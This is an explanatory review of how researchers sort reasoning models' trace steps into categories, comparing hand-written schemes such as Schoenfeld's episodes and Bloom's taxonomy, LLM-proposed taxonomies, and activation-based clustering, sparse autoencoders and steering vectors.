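# Finding Categories of Reasoning in a Model's Activations or Defining Them by Hand

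## What it means to sort a model's reasoning into categories

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. The text of those steps is called the reasoning trace. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) counted an average of 144 sentences per trace when a 14-billion-parameter model worked on ten difficult mathematics questions. Within a trace, a model may restate the problem, choose an approach, calculate, express doubt about a result and try another approach. Researchers sort these steps using a scheme (many papers call it a "taxonomy"), which is a set of categories with rules for assigning steps to them.

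Interest in these categories comes partly from how much reasoning models differ from ordinary ones. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five reasoning models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models, and a larger share of their sentences backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested examples. All five reasoning models were smaller models that DeepSeek had "distilled" from R1, or trained to imitate its output. Much of the research uses these distilled models because anyone can download them and inspect their internal states.

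### From a trace to a set of vectors

Before researchers can categorize a step, they have to decide where it begins and ends. *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for shortening traces, splits them at blank lines. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) splits them at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. Bogdan and colleagues argue for sentences as a compromise, since single words carry too little meaning and paragraphs tend to combine several steps. But a sentence can also contain more than one step. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" in two because it contains a result and a plan to verify it. Most schemes allow only one label per step, so the label leaves out more when the step is longer.

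Methods that look inside the model also need each step as a list of numbers, or vector. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it represents each token as a vector called the token's activation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, each activation has 1,536 entries. A step contains many tokens, so researchers have to get a single vector from them. The 2026 paper by Venhoff and colleagues averages the activations over the tokens of the sentence. SEAL and *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) use the activation at the line break that ends the step. The reason given in the SEAL paper is that this position sums up the finished step and also determines the first token of the next one. But this makes steps harder to sort, because the vector mixes the step just written with the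 one about to start.

### Clustering, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

Each step's vector is a point in a space with one dimension for each entry in the vector. A clustering algorithm puts nearby points into the same group, or cluster. The algorithm numbers the clusters but doesn't name them, so a person or a language model then reads the steps in each cluster and gives it a name.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few ingredients. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied the "Top-K" version to large language models. With one shared offset $b$, its equations are:

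$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the activation. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns it into $n$ scores, one for each entry of a learned dictionary. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds one vector per entry. It multiplies each remaining score by its vector and adds the results to give $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes this as selecting $k$ vectors out of $n$ and rebuilding the input as their weighted sum. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to make the reconstruction error $\mathcal{L}$ small. A dictionary entry, with its direction in activation space, is called a feature.

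Dictionary size affects what an SAE is useful for. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations, enough to represent very specific concepts. To derive reasoning categories, Venhoff and colleagues use only 5 to 50 entries and set $k = 3$, so their SAE behaves like a clustering method in which one sentence can belong to three groups. Neither loss contains a term for reasoning. Training favours directions that account for a lot of the variation between activations, whether or not that variation relates to reasoning.

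A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to make some behaviour more or less frequent. The usual recipe is a difference of means:

$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a(p)$$

$D_+$ is a set of examples that show the behaviour, $D_-$ is a set for comparison, and $a(p)$ is the activation for example $p$. Suppose activations had only two entries, and averaged (3, 1) over checking steps and (1, 1) over all other steps. Then $u$, the difference between these averages, would be (2, 0). Adding $u$ while the model writes should produce more checking, and subtracting it should produce less. But $u$ reflects anything that separates the two sets. If someone built $D_+$ by collecting steps that contain the word "Wait", $u$ may mostly represent that word.

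### Where schemes come from and what they are for

The oldest way to get a set of categories is to define them in advance. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, look for verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal, four behaviours they connect to research on human problem solving. Bogdan and colleagues use eight functions, from setting up the problem to stating the final answer. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) borrows a classification of learning goals from education. People, a keyword list or an annotator model (a language model prompted with the definitions) then apply the labels.

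Alternatively, a language model can read traces and propose the categories. In *Your thoughts tell who you are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) show a language model two traces from different reasoning models on the same question and ask how the traces differ. They worry that researchers who use fixed lists find only what they expected. Their method found that text-only models sometimes "visualize" a molecule by writing out its structural formula, a trait few people would have put on a list. *TRACES* (2026) also starts with an open-ended prompt asking for types of step.

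The remaining approach is to find categories in the activations, by clustering or with an SAE, and name them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues favour this approach, arguing that reasoning behaviours are "fluid, overlapping, and difficult to annotate at scale".

In practice the three routes overlap. Venhoff and colleagues wrote the six categories in their 2025 paper only after examining 100 DeepSeek-R1 traces. TRACES merged the proposed labels by hand. With clustering, a person or a model still has to read each cluster to name it.

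Researchers want schemes for different purposes. Gandhi and colleagues use theirs to explain why some models gain more than others from reinforcement learning (training by reward). Bogdan and colleagues ask which steps matter. They regenerated the rest of a trace 100 times with and without a given sentence, and found that planning and uncertainty sentences shifted the final answer more than calculations did. Chen, Mao and colleagues compare models, and can use their categories to tell with 80–100% accuracy which of two models wrote a trace when the two differ substantially in size, family or specialism. Lee and colleagues are interested in monitoring. In the three reasoning models they studied, steps that the model later commented on favourably were correct 78.1% of the time, against 45.6% for steps it commented on unfavourably. SEAL uses categories to steer a model away from excessive rechecking,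 and TRACES uses them to decide when a model can stop.

How good a category has to be depends on what it is used for. A system that cuts off repetitive traces can use a category that only tracks the word "Wait", provided the word appears at the right moments. But someone who claims that training taught a model to check its work needs a category made up of actual checks.

### Four things a category can track

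Here is a short invented trace for the question 17 × 6:

> 17 times 6 is 102. Wait, let me write that neatly: 102. Dividing back, 102 / 6 = 17. So the answer is 102.

The "Wait" sentence contains the usual cue for checking, but the model doesn't check anything in it. In the "Dividing back" sentence, the model checks the product by division without using that cue.

A category that includes the "Wait" sentence but excludes "Dividing back" groups sentences by wording. "Wait" is a surface cue, which often accompanies a kind of reasoning but can occur without it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that a feature that only detects "wait" could still separate reasoning text from other text very well. Steering with it could even change how the model writes. They therefore require a genuine reasoning feature to stay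 inactive on non-reasoning text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and to stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

The clusters could also reflect topic. All four sentences are about small whole numbers, so they could be grouped together, well away from sentences about molecules, because of their subject. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, model the activation at a possible checking step as a sum of three parts: a behaviour direction, present only if the model is really committed to the behaviour; a part that depends on the question and context; and noise. The behaviour direction is not necessarily the largest of the three.

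A category can also describe a step's role in the text, which is the purpose a reader of the whole trace would see in it. Role depends on what came before. For example, "Dividing back, 102 / 6 = 17" is a check because 102 had already appeared in the trace, but the same equation would be the main calculation if the question were "what is 102 / 6?" Readers can agree about roles quite well. Pairs of annotators using the eight step labels of Lee and colleagues reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.885, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators were four of the paper's own authors, which probably raised the agreement.

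Finally, the categories can describe the computation inside the network. When the model writes "102 / 6 = 17", it may have divided 102 by 6 or copied the 17 from the question, and the text is the same either way. Lee and colleagues found a similar gap between text and computation when they compared the links between steps in their annotation with a causal measure from Bogdan and colleagues, which blocks the model's attention to one step and records how much the later ones change. The measure predicted the links no better than guessing that each step depends on the ones nearest to it. Distance between steps adds a lot of noise to such measurements, so some of the mismatch may come from the measure itself. There is also evidence that activations hold more than word choice. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found steering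 vectors that make a model backtrack although the vectors do not translate directly into backtracking words.

The main dispute is whether categories found in activations reflect reasoning operations or only wording and topic. A reasoning operation is what a step does towards solving the problem, however the step is worded. Showing that a category corresponds to the role of a step would resolve much of the dispute, but it is harder to show that the category corresponds to a computation.

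### Three ways of labelling the same four sentences

Suppose each sentence counts as one step. A keyword rule in the style of SEAL labels a step as reflection if it contains a word such as "Wait", as transition if it contains a word such as "Alternatively", and as execution otherwise. This rule mislabels both interesting sentences. SEAL splits a trace into steps at blank lines, so if the model had written the trace as a single paragraph, it would count as one step, and the word "Wait" would cause all of it, including the answer, to be labeled as reflection.

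A careful annotator with careful rules does better. Under the instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), the annotator labels a step "verification" only if it checks a result "that has already been computed" against a known condition, and labels a step that only restates an established result "other". These rules classify both sentences correctly, but other instructions might not. Zhang and colleagues gave their annotator model one step at a time and defined reflection as checking earlier reasoning and stating uncertainty. "Dividing back" states no uncertainty and is hard to recognise as a check without the preceding sentences. They report over 85% agreement between every pair of their labelling methods, including keyword matching. But this is raw agreement over all steps, and if most steps are plainly neither reflection nor backtracking, two methods can agree that often and still disagree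 about sentences like these.

Four sentences aren't enough to tell what a clustering algorithm would do, because it forms clusters from thousands of reasoning steps, and the clusters depend on the model, the layer and how each step is turned into a single vector. The table gives two possible outcomes.

| Sentence | Keyword rule | Careful annotator | Clusters that follow wording and topic | Clusters that follow operations |
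|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 times 6 is 102. | execution | calculation | with other arithmetic | with calculations |
| Wait, let me write that neatly: 102. | reflection | restatement | with other "Wait" sentences | with restatements |
| Dividing back, 102 / 6 = 17. | execution | check | with other arithmetic | with checks |
| So the answer is 102. | execution | final answer | with other "So the answer" sentences | with final answers |

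An SAE could produce a mixture of the two kinds of cluster. With three features per sentence, "Dividing back" might activate one for arithmetic, one for division and one for checking, and its category would then depend on which was strongest. Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect features to capture the cue rather than the reasoning. A word like "wait" is the same every time, while the reasoning around it varies, and a sparse code keeps the constant part more easily. Their argument uses a deliberately simplified model of activations, so it needs testing on real ones. In a real trace, the informative cases are those where a cue or a check appears without the other, because an ordinary "Wait, is that right?" followed by a real check would fall in the same category under either kind of clustering.

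## The case for categories defined in advance by people

Some researchers write down their categories, and the rules for applying them, before they label any traces, partly so that they can find out from the traces if they are wrong. If they define checking in advance and predict that models that check more will also learn more, the prediction can fail. It is harder to be wrong about a cluster, because researchers read its contents before choosing a name that fits.

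Written definitions also carry over from one model to another. Clusters and SAE features come from a particular model's activations, and a second model may have nothing that corresponds to them. A definition of "verify" applies to any trace that an annotator can read, including a transcript of a person thinking aloud. Psychologists have collected such transcripts for decades, and several schemes borrow their categories from that research.

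Defining categories "in advance" is a matter of degree. Venhoff and colleagues wrote their categories after reading traces, and even researchers who start from an older theory adjust it after a first look at the data. But both fix their definitions before doing the labelling that their results depend on.

### A prediction about which models improve

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind. They used reinforcement learning to train two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores and trained for 250 steps. From about step 30, Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60% accuracy, compared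 with about 30% for Llama.

To explain the gap, Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to count their four behaviours in each trace: verification (systematically checking intermediate results), backtracking (explicitly revising an approach after finding an error), subgoal setting, and backward chaining (working backwards from the goal). Qwen showed more of all four than Llama even before reinforcement learning. Since this kind of training can only strengthen what already appears in successful attempts, Gandhi and colleagues proposed that a model needs some of these behaviours at the start to improve.

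The researchers then taught Llama the behaviours. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet play 1,200 Countdown games using only certain behaviours, and fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of the resulting traces before starting reinforcement learning. After this step, which they call priming, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Practice at writing longer answers does not account for the gain, because Llama reached only about 30–35% in two control conditions where the priming traces contained either no reasoning or a run of placeholder tokens as long as the real reasoning.

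Gandhi and colleagues also primed Llama with traces that showed all four behaviours but reached wrong answers, and it did as well as with traces that reached right ones. To test whether the effect depended on practising Countdown, they prepared two 8.3-million-token sets of mathematical web documents, one rich in the four behaviours and one with few of them. Llama trained on the first set went on to improve about as much as Qwen, while the second set helped little.

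The prediction could have failed at any of these points, and the wrong-answer result is hard to explain without something like these categories. But the experiment leaves gaps. All five of the priming sets that differ in behaviour include backtracking, so we don't know what verification or subgoal setting would do alone. The reinforcement learning covered two small models and one game. No priming set included the phrases without the behaviours, such as "Let's verify this result" with no check after it, so Llama may have gained partly from picking up phrases that lead it to keep trying.

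A change late in Qwen's training suggests that the model could check its answers without putting the checks into words. At first Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found one that worked, without commenting on the failures. This makes the scheme less reliable for measuring behaviour, because Gandhi and colleagues identify each behaviour by "its pattern in the reasoning tokens". Their count of verification could fall while the model was still rejecting wrong answers.

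### Categories from research on human problem solving

In a 1985 book, the mathematics education researcher Alan Schoenfeld analysed hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar problems. He divided the sessions into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying. Many students knew enough mathematics but failed because they started exploring right after reading the problem, without analysing it or making a plan. A later version of the scheme adds a seventh category, monitoring, for remarks about one's own progress.

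In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied these episodes to 38 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. They preferred Schoenfeld's categories to better-known alternatives because he designed them for labeling what people do. George Pólya's four phases, from understanding the problem to looking back, are advice for students and give little detail about what happens within each phase.

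Annotators labelled each paragraph of the solutions as general work on the problem, exploration or verification, and gave each sentence within it one of the seven episode labels. With both labels, they can record that a model is planning or calculating as part of a check. If the model in the invented 17 × 6 trace had put its check in a separate paragraph, they could label "Dividing back, 102 / 6 = 17" as a calculation and the paragraph as verification.

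Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) extended the scheme in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*. They added an "answer" episode, dropped the paragraph labels and had GPT-5 label 410,991 sentences from 15 models working on 100 olympiad-level problems. The table gives the share of tokens in four of the episodes, as a range across models.

| Episode | Seven reasoning models | Five ordinary models |
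|---|---|---|
| Implement | 34–38% | 41–66% |
| Analyze | 25–31% | 13–23% |
| Explore | 9–14% | 0.2–2.6% |
| Verify | 9–12% | 3–5% |

These figures are shares of tokens, so the longer output of reasoning models does not explain the differences. But part of the gap probably comes from comparing reasoning models' drafts with ordinary models' finished answers. The study also covers three commercial reasoning models whose traces are hidden. In their visible answers, exploration takes up less than 1% of the tokens, about as little as in ordinary models.

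Li, Fan and colleagues also looked for patterns that go with correct answers, using 500 traces from five of the reasoning models. They fitted a logistic regression, in which a positive weight means that a feature of the trace raises the predicted chance of a correct answer. The share of tokens spent exploring had a weight of −0.54, while moving from exploring to monitoring had +0.41 and moving from exploring to analysing had +0.31. These results fit Schoenfeld's account of students, which says that exploring is risky when the solver doesn't step back from it. But models may also explore more on harder problems, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway.

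A fixed scheme is most clearly useful for comparing versions of the same model. Several groups have trained reasoning models to write less, but a drop in length alone doesn't show what the model has stopped doing. One method, L1, cut the average output of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 9,897 tokens to 2,437, and the share spent verifying fell from 11.4% to 7.0%. A method by Arora and Zanette cut the output to 5,312 tokens, with 9.9% spent verifying. Other researchers can also reuse the labels. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026), which presents another method for shortening traces, trained a classifier on the existing Schoenfeld labels, applied it to its own shorter traces and found that the shares had barely changed.

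### Other theories, other boundaries

Bloom's taxonomy of learning goals has six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos use these levels to identify the type of thinking in each step of a reasoning trace. They have their annotator model, Llama-3.3-70B, divide the trace into steps and instruct it to "segment by cognitive function, not by sentence", so a step can be a clause or several sentences.

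The researchers labelled traces from seven reasoning models on mathematics problems that ranged from grade-school to competition level. Applying made up 27–44% of the steps and creating less than 1% in every model. Surprisingly, remembering accounted for 28.4% of Phi-4-Reasoning's steps, compared with 9–14% in the other six models, and removing the model's detailed system prompt hardly changed this. When the researchers read some of the traces, they found that the model often ended by repeating its intended answer and planned format. These repetitions counted as remembering because the researchers' definition includes restating information.

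So a fixed scheme can draw attention to behaviour that nobody was looking for. But the researchers had to read the traces to identify it, and "remembering" is a misleading name for it. The same model looks ordinary in the Schoenfeld data of Li, Fan and colleagues, where reading takes up about 4% of its tokens and answering 3%. The two studies used different problems, so it is hard to say how much of the contrast comes from the schemes.

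The two theories also divide reasoning differently. Bloom's taxonomy classifies recalling a theorem and repeating the question as remembering, and explaining the question in new words as understanding. Schoenfeld's scheme classifies both repeating and rephrasing the question as reading, and recalling a theorem as analysing. Neither theory was about language models, and agreement between annotators would not show which categories suit these models better, because people can apply either set of rules consistently.

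Zoumpoulidi and colleagues tried to predict whether an answer was correct from the length of the trace, the proportions of the six levels and the transitions between them. Their predictor's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct trace above a randomly chosen incorrect one, was 0.676, compared with 0.613 for length alone and 0.5 for guessing. Its accuracy rose only from 62.3% to 63.1%. The levels add a little information beyond length.

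*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest scheme, with 28 elements collected from the cognitive science literature. Some are properties that valid reasoning should keep throughout, such as logical coherence. Others are ways of controlling one's own reasoning, such as choosing a strategy, or ways of organising knowledge, such as a hierarchy or a chain of causes. The rest are operations such as verification and backtracking. Earlier schemes mostly cover the operations and some of the ways of controlling reasoning.

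With this scheme they compared 192,000 traces from 18 models with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. A comparison like this has to rest on what both groups put into words, because nobody has activations for those people to cluster alongside a model's. The models showed nearly every element in the scheme. Much like Schoenfeld's students, they most often began constructing a solution before working out what the problem involved, whereas successful traces from both models and people first identified the relevant features and constraints. People's reasoning became incoherent when it went wrong, but incorrect model traces were still highly coherent.

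Li, Kargupta and colleagues then told models to follow the pattern. For example, they told the model to approach a dilemma by identifying the competing positions, then generating possible resolutions and working out the consequences of each, as in successful traces. The strongest models became more accurate, with a gain of 18.8 percentage points on dilemmas and 9.7 points on ill-structured problems. Weaker models became less accurate. The gain suggests that the categories describe something useful about the order of reasoning steps, at least for models that can carry out each step when told to.

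### Labelling the relations between steps

Whether a step is a check depends on what came before it, which is a problem for schemes that label each step separately. ReasoningFlow, a scheme by Lee and colleagues, has eight labels for steps and 14 for relations between steps. A "verify" relation links a step to a later plan to check it. A "backtrack" relation links a plan to the one that replaces it. "Support" links a statement to a later step that reaches the same conclusion independently, and "attack" links it to a later step that contradicts or corrects it.

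In the 17 × 6 trace, "Dividing back, 102 / 6 = 17" would be an ordinary reasoning step. A support relation could link it to "17 times 6 is 102" to show that it confirms the earlier result. The sentence that begins with "Wait" would be a restatement, linked to the number it repeats.

Lee and colleagues applied the scheme to 1,260 traces from three reasoning models and two ordinary ones, covering competition mathematics, science questions and debates. On average, the models checked intermediate steps 19.1 times per trace and complete solutions 6.1 times. Earlier research had concentrated on checks of complete solutions, after which the model usually repeats its answer whether or not it is right. Checks of intermediate steps seem more useful. When they led to an explicit correction, 64% of the original steps were valid, compared with 84% of the corrected ones.

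The relations between steps also let researchers follow an error through a trace, which they couldn't do with a list of labelled steps, however accurate. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer, 6.0% fed into an answer that was still correct, and only 14.4% contributed to a wrong answer.

Combinations of labels can describe behaviours that have no label of their own. In the first version of the scheme, from 2025, Lee and colleagues already treated proof by contradiction as a pattern of steps and relations. In the larger dataset, they found 161 cases of it by looking for an assumption that a later reasoning step attacks. By looking for chains of assumptions, they also found 2,514 cases in which the model worked through one possibility at a time.

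The patterns are also similar across reasoning models with different origins. Lee and colleagues compared how often each combination occurs, using a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance between QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 was 0.010, while the distance between the corresponding ordinary models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, was 0.083. Reasoning training seems to have made the models' patterns more similar. Finding this out requires applying the same categories to all four models.

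### From hand-made labels to activations

Categories written by people can also help researchers study a model's internals. A 2025 paper by Venhoff and colleagues is a typical example. Its six categories are initialization, deduction, adding knowledge, testing examples, estimating uncertainty and backtracking, each with a one-line definition. Backtracking, for instance, means that the model "decides to change its approach".

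Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten areas, such as spatial reasoning, probability and lateral thinking. Three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, produced the traces. GPT-4o then divided each trace into labelled stretches of text, splitting a sentence if it contained more than one behaviour.

To connect each labelled stretch with activations, they measured the token just before it and tokens from the stretch itself, up to ten in all. The earlier token matters because the model produces the first word of the behaviour from the activation at that point, so any sign that the model is about to backtrack should already be present there.

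Venhoff and colleagues then applied the difference-of-means recipe at each layer $\ell$ to get a vector $u_\ell^c$ for each category $c$. The first set, $D_+$, contains the traces with at least one stretch in the category, each represented by its average activation over those stretches. The comparison set, $D_-$, is the whole dataset, including the traces in $D_+$. The vector for backtracking therefore points from the model's average activation towards its average activation on stretches that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking. They rescaled each vector to the length of the mean activation at that layer, so that all had comparable strength.

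This gives one candidate vector per layer. To choose among them, they estimated how strongly each would affect the model's next-token predictions if they added it just before a labelled stretch. Running the model again for every candidate would be expensive, so they used attribution patching, which approximates the effect from a gradient:

$$\Delta L \approx (u_\ell^c)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_\ell}$$

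Here $L$ measures the change in the predictions. The gradient $\partial L / \partial a_\ell$ measures how sensitive $L$ is to a small change in each entry of the layer's activation $a_\ell$, and multiplying it by the vector estimates the effect of adding that vector. They chose the layer with the largest estimated effect but excluded early layers where the vectors closely resembled the model's representations of single tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they chose layer 12 for every behaviour.

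Finally, Venhoff and colleagues steered the models on 50 new tasks, leaving out initialization and deduction because ordinary models do these just as much. Adding the vector for backtracking, uncertainty or example testing increased the share of tokens showing that behaviour, and subtracting it reduced the share. Most of the vectors pointed in clearly different directions, although those for uncertainty and backtracking overlapped somewhat. They conclude that the models represent these behaviours as separate directions.

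Defenders of hand-made categories can count this as a considerable success, because definitions based on reading text led to directions that change what the model writes. But the vector depends on which features of the text GPT-4o used to assign the labels. If it often relied on the word "Wait", steering could produce more text that GPT-4o would label as backtracking without making the model change its approach more often. Avoiding the early layers guards against vectors that match a single token, but a later layer can still represent a habit of phrasing. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o missed some behaviours and labelled others that weren't there.

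### What a fixed list leaves out

Researchers who use a predefined list can count only the behaviours on it. Gandhi and colleagues chose their four behaviours partly because they are easy to identify, and say that others deserve study, such as making analogies and recognising what one already knows. Researchers across the field seem to have the same preference. Li, Kargupta and colleagues surveyed 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models and found that 46% examined sequential organisation, such as step-by-step reasoning, and only 9% examined backward chaining.

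An annotation prompt can also hide the fact that a category is missing. Venhoff and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only their six labels and to leave out any unlabelled text at the end of a trace. An unfamiliar behaviour would then be either left out or given the nearest available label, and the resulting percentages would look complete.

There are partial remedies for an incomplete list. Chen, Mao and colleagues, whose categories come from a language model, include the label "Not in Taxonomy" in their annotation prompt for anything the list doesn't cover. If annotators use such a label often, the list is incomplete, but researchers still have to read the text given that label to find out what is missing. Categories can also be added later, as monitoring and then answering were to Schoenfeld's list. A longer list, such as the one with 28 elements, leaves less out but gives annotators more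 chances to confuse similar categories.

Defenders of a fixed list can accept that it isn't a good tool for discovery and still say that testing a claim requires definitions that don't change. Gandhi and colleagues didn't need a complete list of reasoning behaviours to show that four of them affected how much Llama learned.

### When annotators label by phrase

The other main objection is more damaging, because it concerns the behaviours that are on the list. Definitions often come with sample phrases, and an annotator can match the phrases without judging what the step does. The guidebook that Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote for human annotators, and also gave to language models, has this under "Verify":

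> **Keywords/Indicators:** "Let me double-check...", "This is consistent with...", "Plugging it back in..."

The first of these announces a check that may never come. The third is closer to the check itself.

GPT-4o also seems to label by phrase in a trace that Venhoff and colleagues published. In the trace, the reasoning model works out the chance of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. Halfway through the calculation it writes "Let me calculate that:", which GPT-4o labels as initialization, a category meant for restating the task and giving first thoughts. GPT-4o labels "Hmm, let's see." as uncertainty, though the reasoning model hasn't written that it is unsure of anything.

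Li, Zhang and colleagues anticipated the objection. They wrote in their guidebook that "while keywords can be helpful, always consider the context of the sentence", and they listed difficult cases. One is "Wait, 7/4 times 4 is 7." Annotators should label it as analysis despite the "Wait", because it is a small arithmetic check within the working and not a separate stage of verification. A keyword rule couldn't make that distinction. The guidance also seems to help. With the guidebook in its prompt, GPT-4.1 gave 74% of paragraphs the same label as people did, up from 44% without it.

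But the label then depends heavily on the rule. In this example, the guidebook's rule avoids labelling by phrase but excludes a real check. If small checks in the middle of the reasoning are as common as Lee and colleagues found, the "verify" category may miss many of them. The guidebook still decides other difficult cases by wording. For example, it counts a sentence about where two lines meet as exploration because the sentence ends in a question mark. It also says that analysis involves no concrete calculation, but gives the calculation of a slope as an example of analysis.

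The remaining errors lean towards labelling too many sentences as verification. On a test set of human-labelled sentences, GPT-4.1 gave about 28% that label, while people gave it to about 20%. GPT-4.1 may have relied on particular phrases, or it may have counted small checks that the guidebook excludes. The totals aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

Distinct vocabulary doesn't prove that the categories capture real differences in behaviour either. Li, Fan and colleagues take it as a sign that they do, and show that each episode has its own typical words, such as "maybe" and "suspect" for exploring. But the earlier guidebook already gives "Maybe we can try..." as an indicator of exploring. If GPT-5 works from similar definitions, "maybe" will be common in that category even if GPT-5 assigns the label by that word alone.

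People who write schemes can reply that their rules are at least public, so a critic can find a bad rule and propose a better one. Some schemes already have rules that make cue words less important. In the Bloom scheme, a phrase such as "Let me..." belongs to the operation it introduces, so it can't be a separate step. ReasoningFlow could go further by helping researchers count the checks that a model announces but never performs. Its "verify" relation leads only to the plan to check something, which is often just the announcement. If the model carries out the check, there should also be a later step that supports or attacks the original result, so researchers could count the "verify" relations with no such step after them.

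## The case for categories proposed by a language model reading the traces

Some researchers agree that categories should come from the data but see no need to look for them in activations. A reasoning trace is text, so a language model can read it and identify patterns, such as one model repeating the same steps without making progress or another solving an algebra problem by writing code. The resulting categories come with names and definitions, which clusters of activations lack. Qualitative researchers do something similar, called inductive coding, when they derive categories from interviews instead of starting from a theory.

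### Features that tell two models apart

The LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy (LOT), by Chen, Mao and colleagues, builds a list of features that distinguish the traces of two particular reasoning models. It starts with an empty list and one question that both models have answered. The annotator model, Llama-3.3-70B, reads the two traces and describes how they differ, giving each proposed feature a name, a definition and an example. The researchers label each trace with a codename for the model that wrote it, such as "Omelet", because the real name could reveal the model's size or specialism.

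The annotator model then applies the list to a batch of 40 more pairs of traces. It records either whether each feature is present in a trace or how many sentences show it. This turns a trace into a vector $x$ with one entry $x_c$ per feature, and a logistic regression learns to predict the author:

$$P(\text{model A} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_c w_c x_c)}}$$

A positive weight $w_c$ means that feature $c$ points to model A, and $b$ is a constant. The classifier then predicts which model wrote each trace in new pairs. If it gets a pair wrong, the annotator model reads that pair with the correct models marked and proposes features that are missing from the list. The annotator labels another batch with the longer list, and the classifier trains again. The process ends when 20 pairs in a row bring no change, or when it has used twice as many pairs as the training set contains.

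If the list contained only "checks the result" and both models checked equally often, the classifier would soon get a pair wrong, and the annotator model would have to find another difference.

Chen, Mao and colleagues applied LOT to 24,444 traces from 12 models. It distinguished the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) from the largest (32 billion) with 80–93% accuracy, depending on the dataset, and was less accurate when the models were closer in size. As a baseline, the same annotator model labelled the traces with the four categories of Gandhi and colleagues. Across the Qwen3 comparisons, LOT was on average 11.7 percentage points more accurate than this baseline, though on one mathematics dataset the two were about equal for all but the smallest models.

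LOT also found behaviours that are missing from most fixed lists. On 20% of the mathematics questions, Seed-Coder-8B, which learned to reason from programming data alone, wrote a Python function to solve the problem. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus repeatedly checked whether its answer was in the required format. LOT described this checking directly, whereas the Bloom scheme had labelled very similar behaviour in a sibling model as "remembering".

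### What the accuracy measures

The headline figure makes the comparison with the four fixed categories look more one-sided than it is. Chen, Mao and colleagues also published results comparing one model, AceReason-Nemotron-14B, with five others on five datasets. The table shows average accuracy over these 25 comparisons.

| Features | Presence only | Number of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Four fixed categories | 60% | 77% |
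| LOT | 72% | 85% |

Counting sentences helps more than changing the categories. The four fixed categories with counts do better than LOT without counts. LOT also has more features, about 18 per run in one test, so some of its remaining lead may come from its longer list. A fairer baseline would be a long fixed list, such as the one with 28 elements. Some individual results are noisy. One dataset has only 15 test questions, so a 13-point lead there is a difference of about two questions.

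The abstract of the conference version, *Discover the distinguishing and effective reasoning patterns among LLMs via an LLM*, presents accuracy at predicting which model wrote a trace as the test of the patterns' quality. But this accuracy measures how well features identify a model. A favourite phrase could score well, and an operation that both models perform equally often would score badly however important it is to their reasoning. Chen, Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that if two models differ in several ways, LOT can stop after finding any subset of those differences that separates them.

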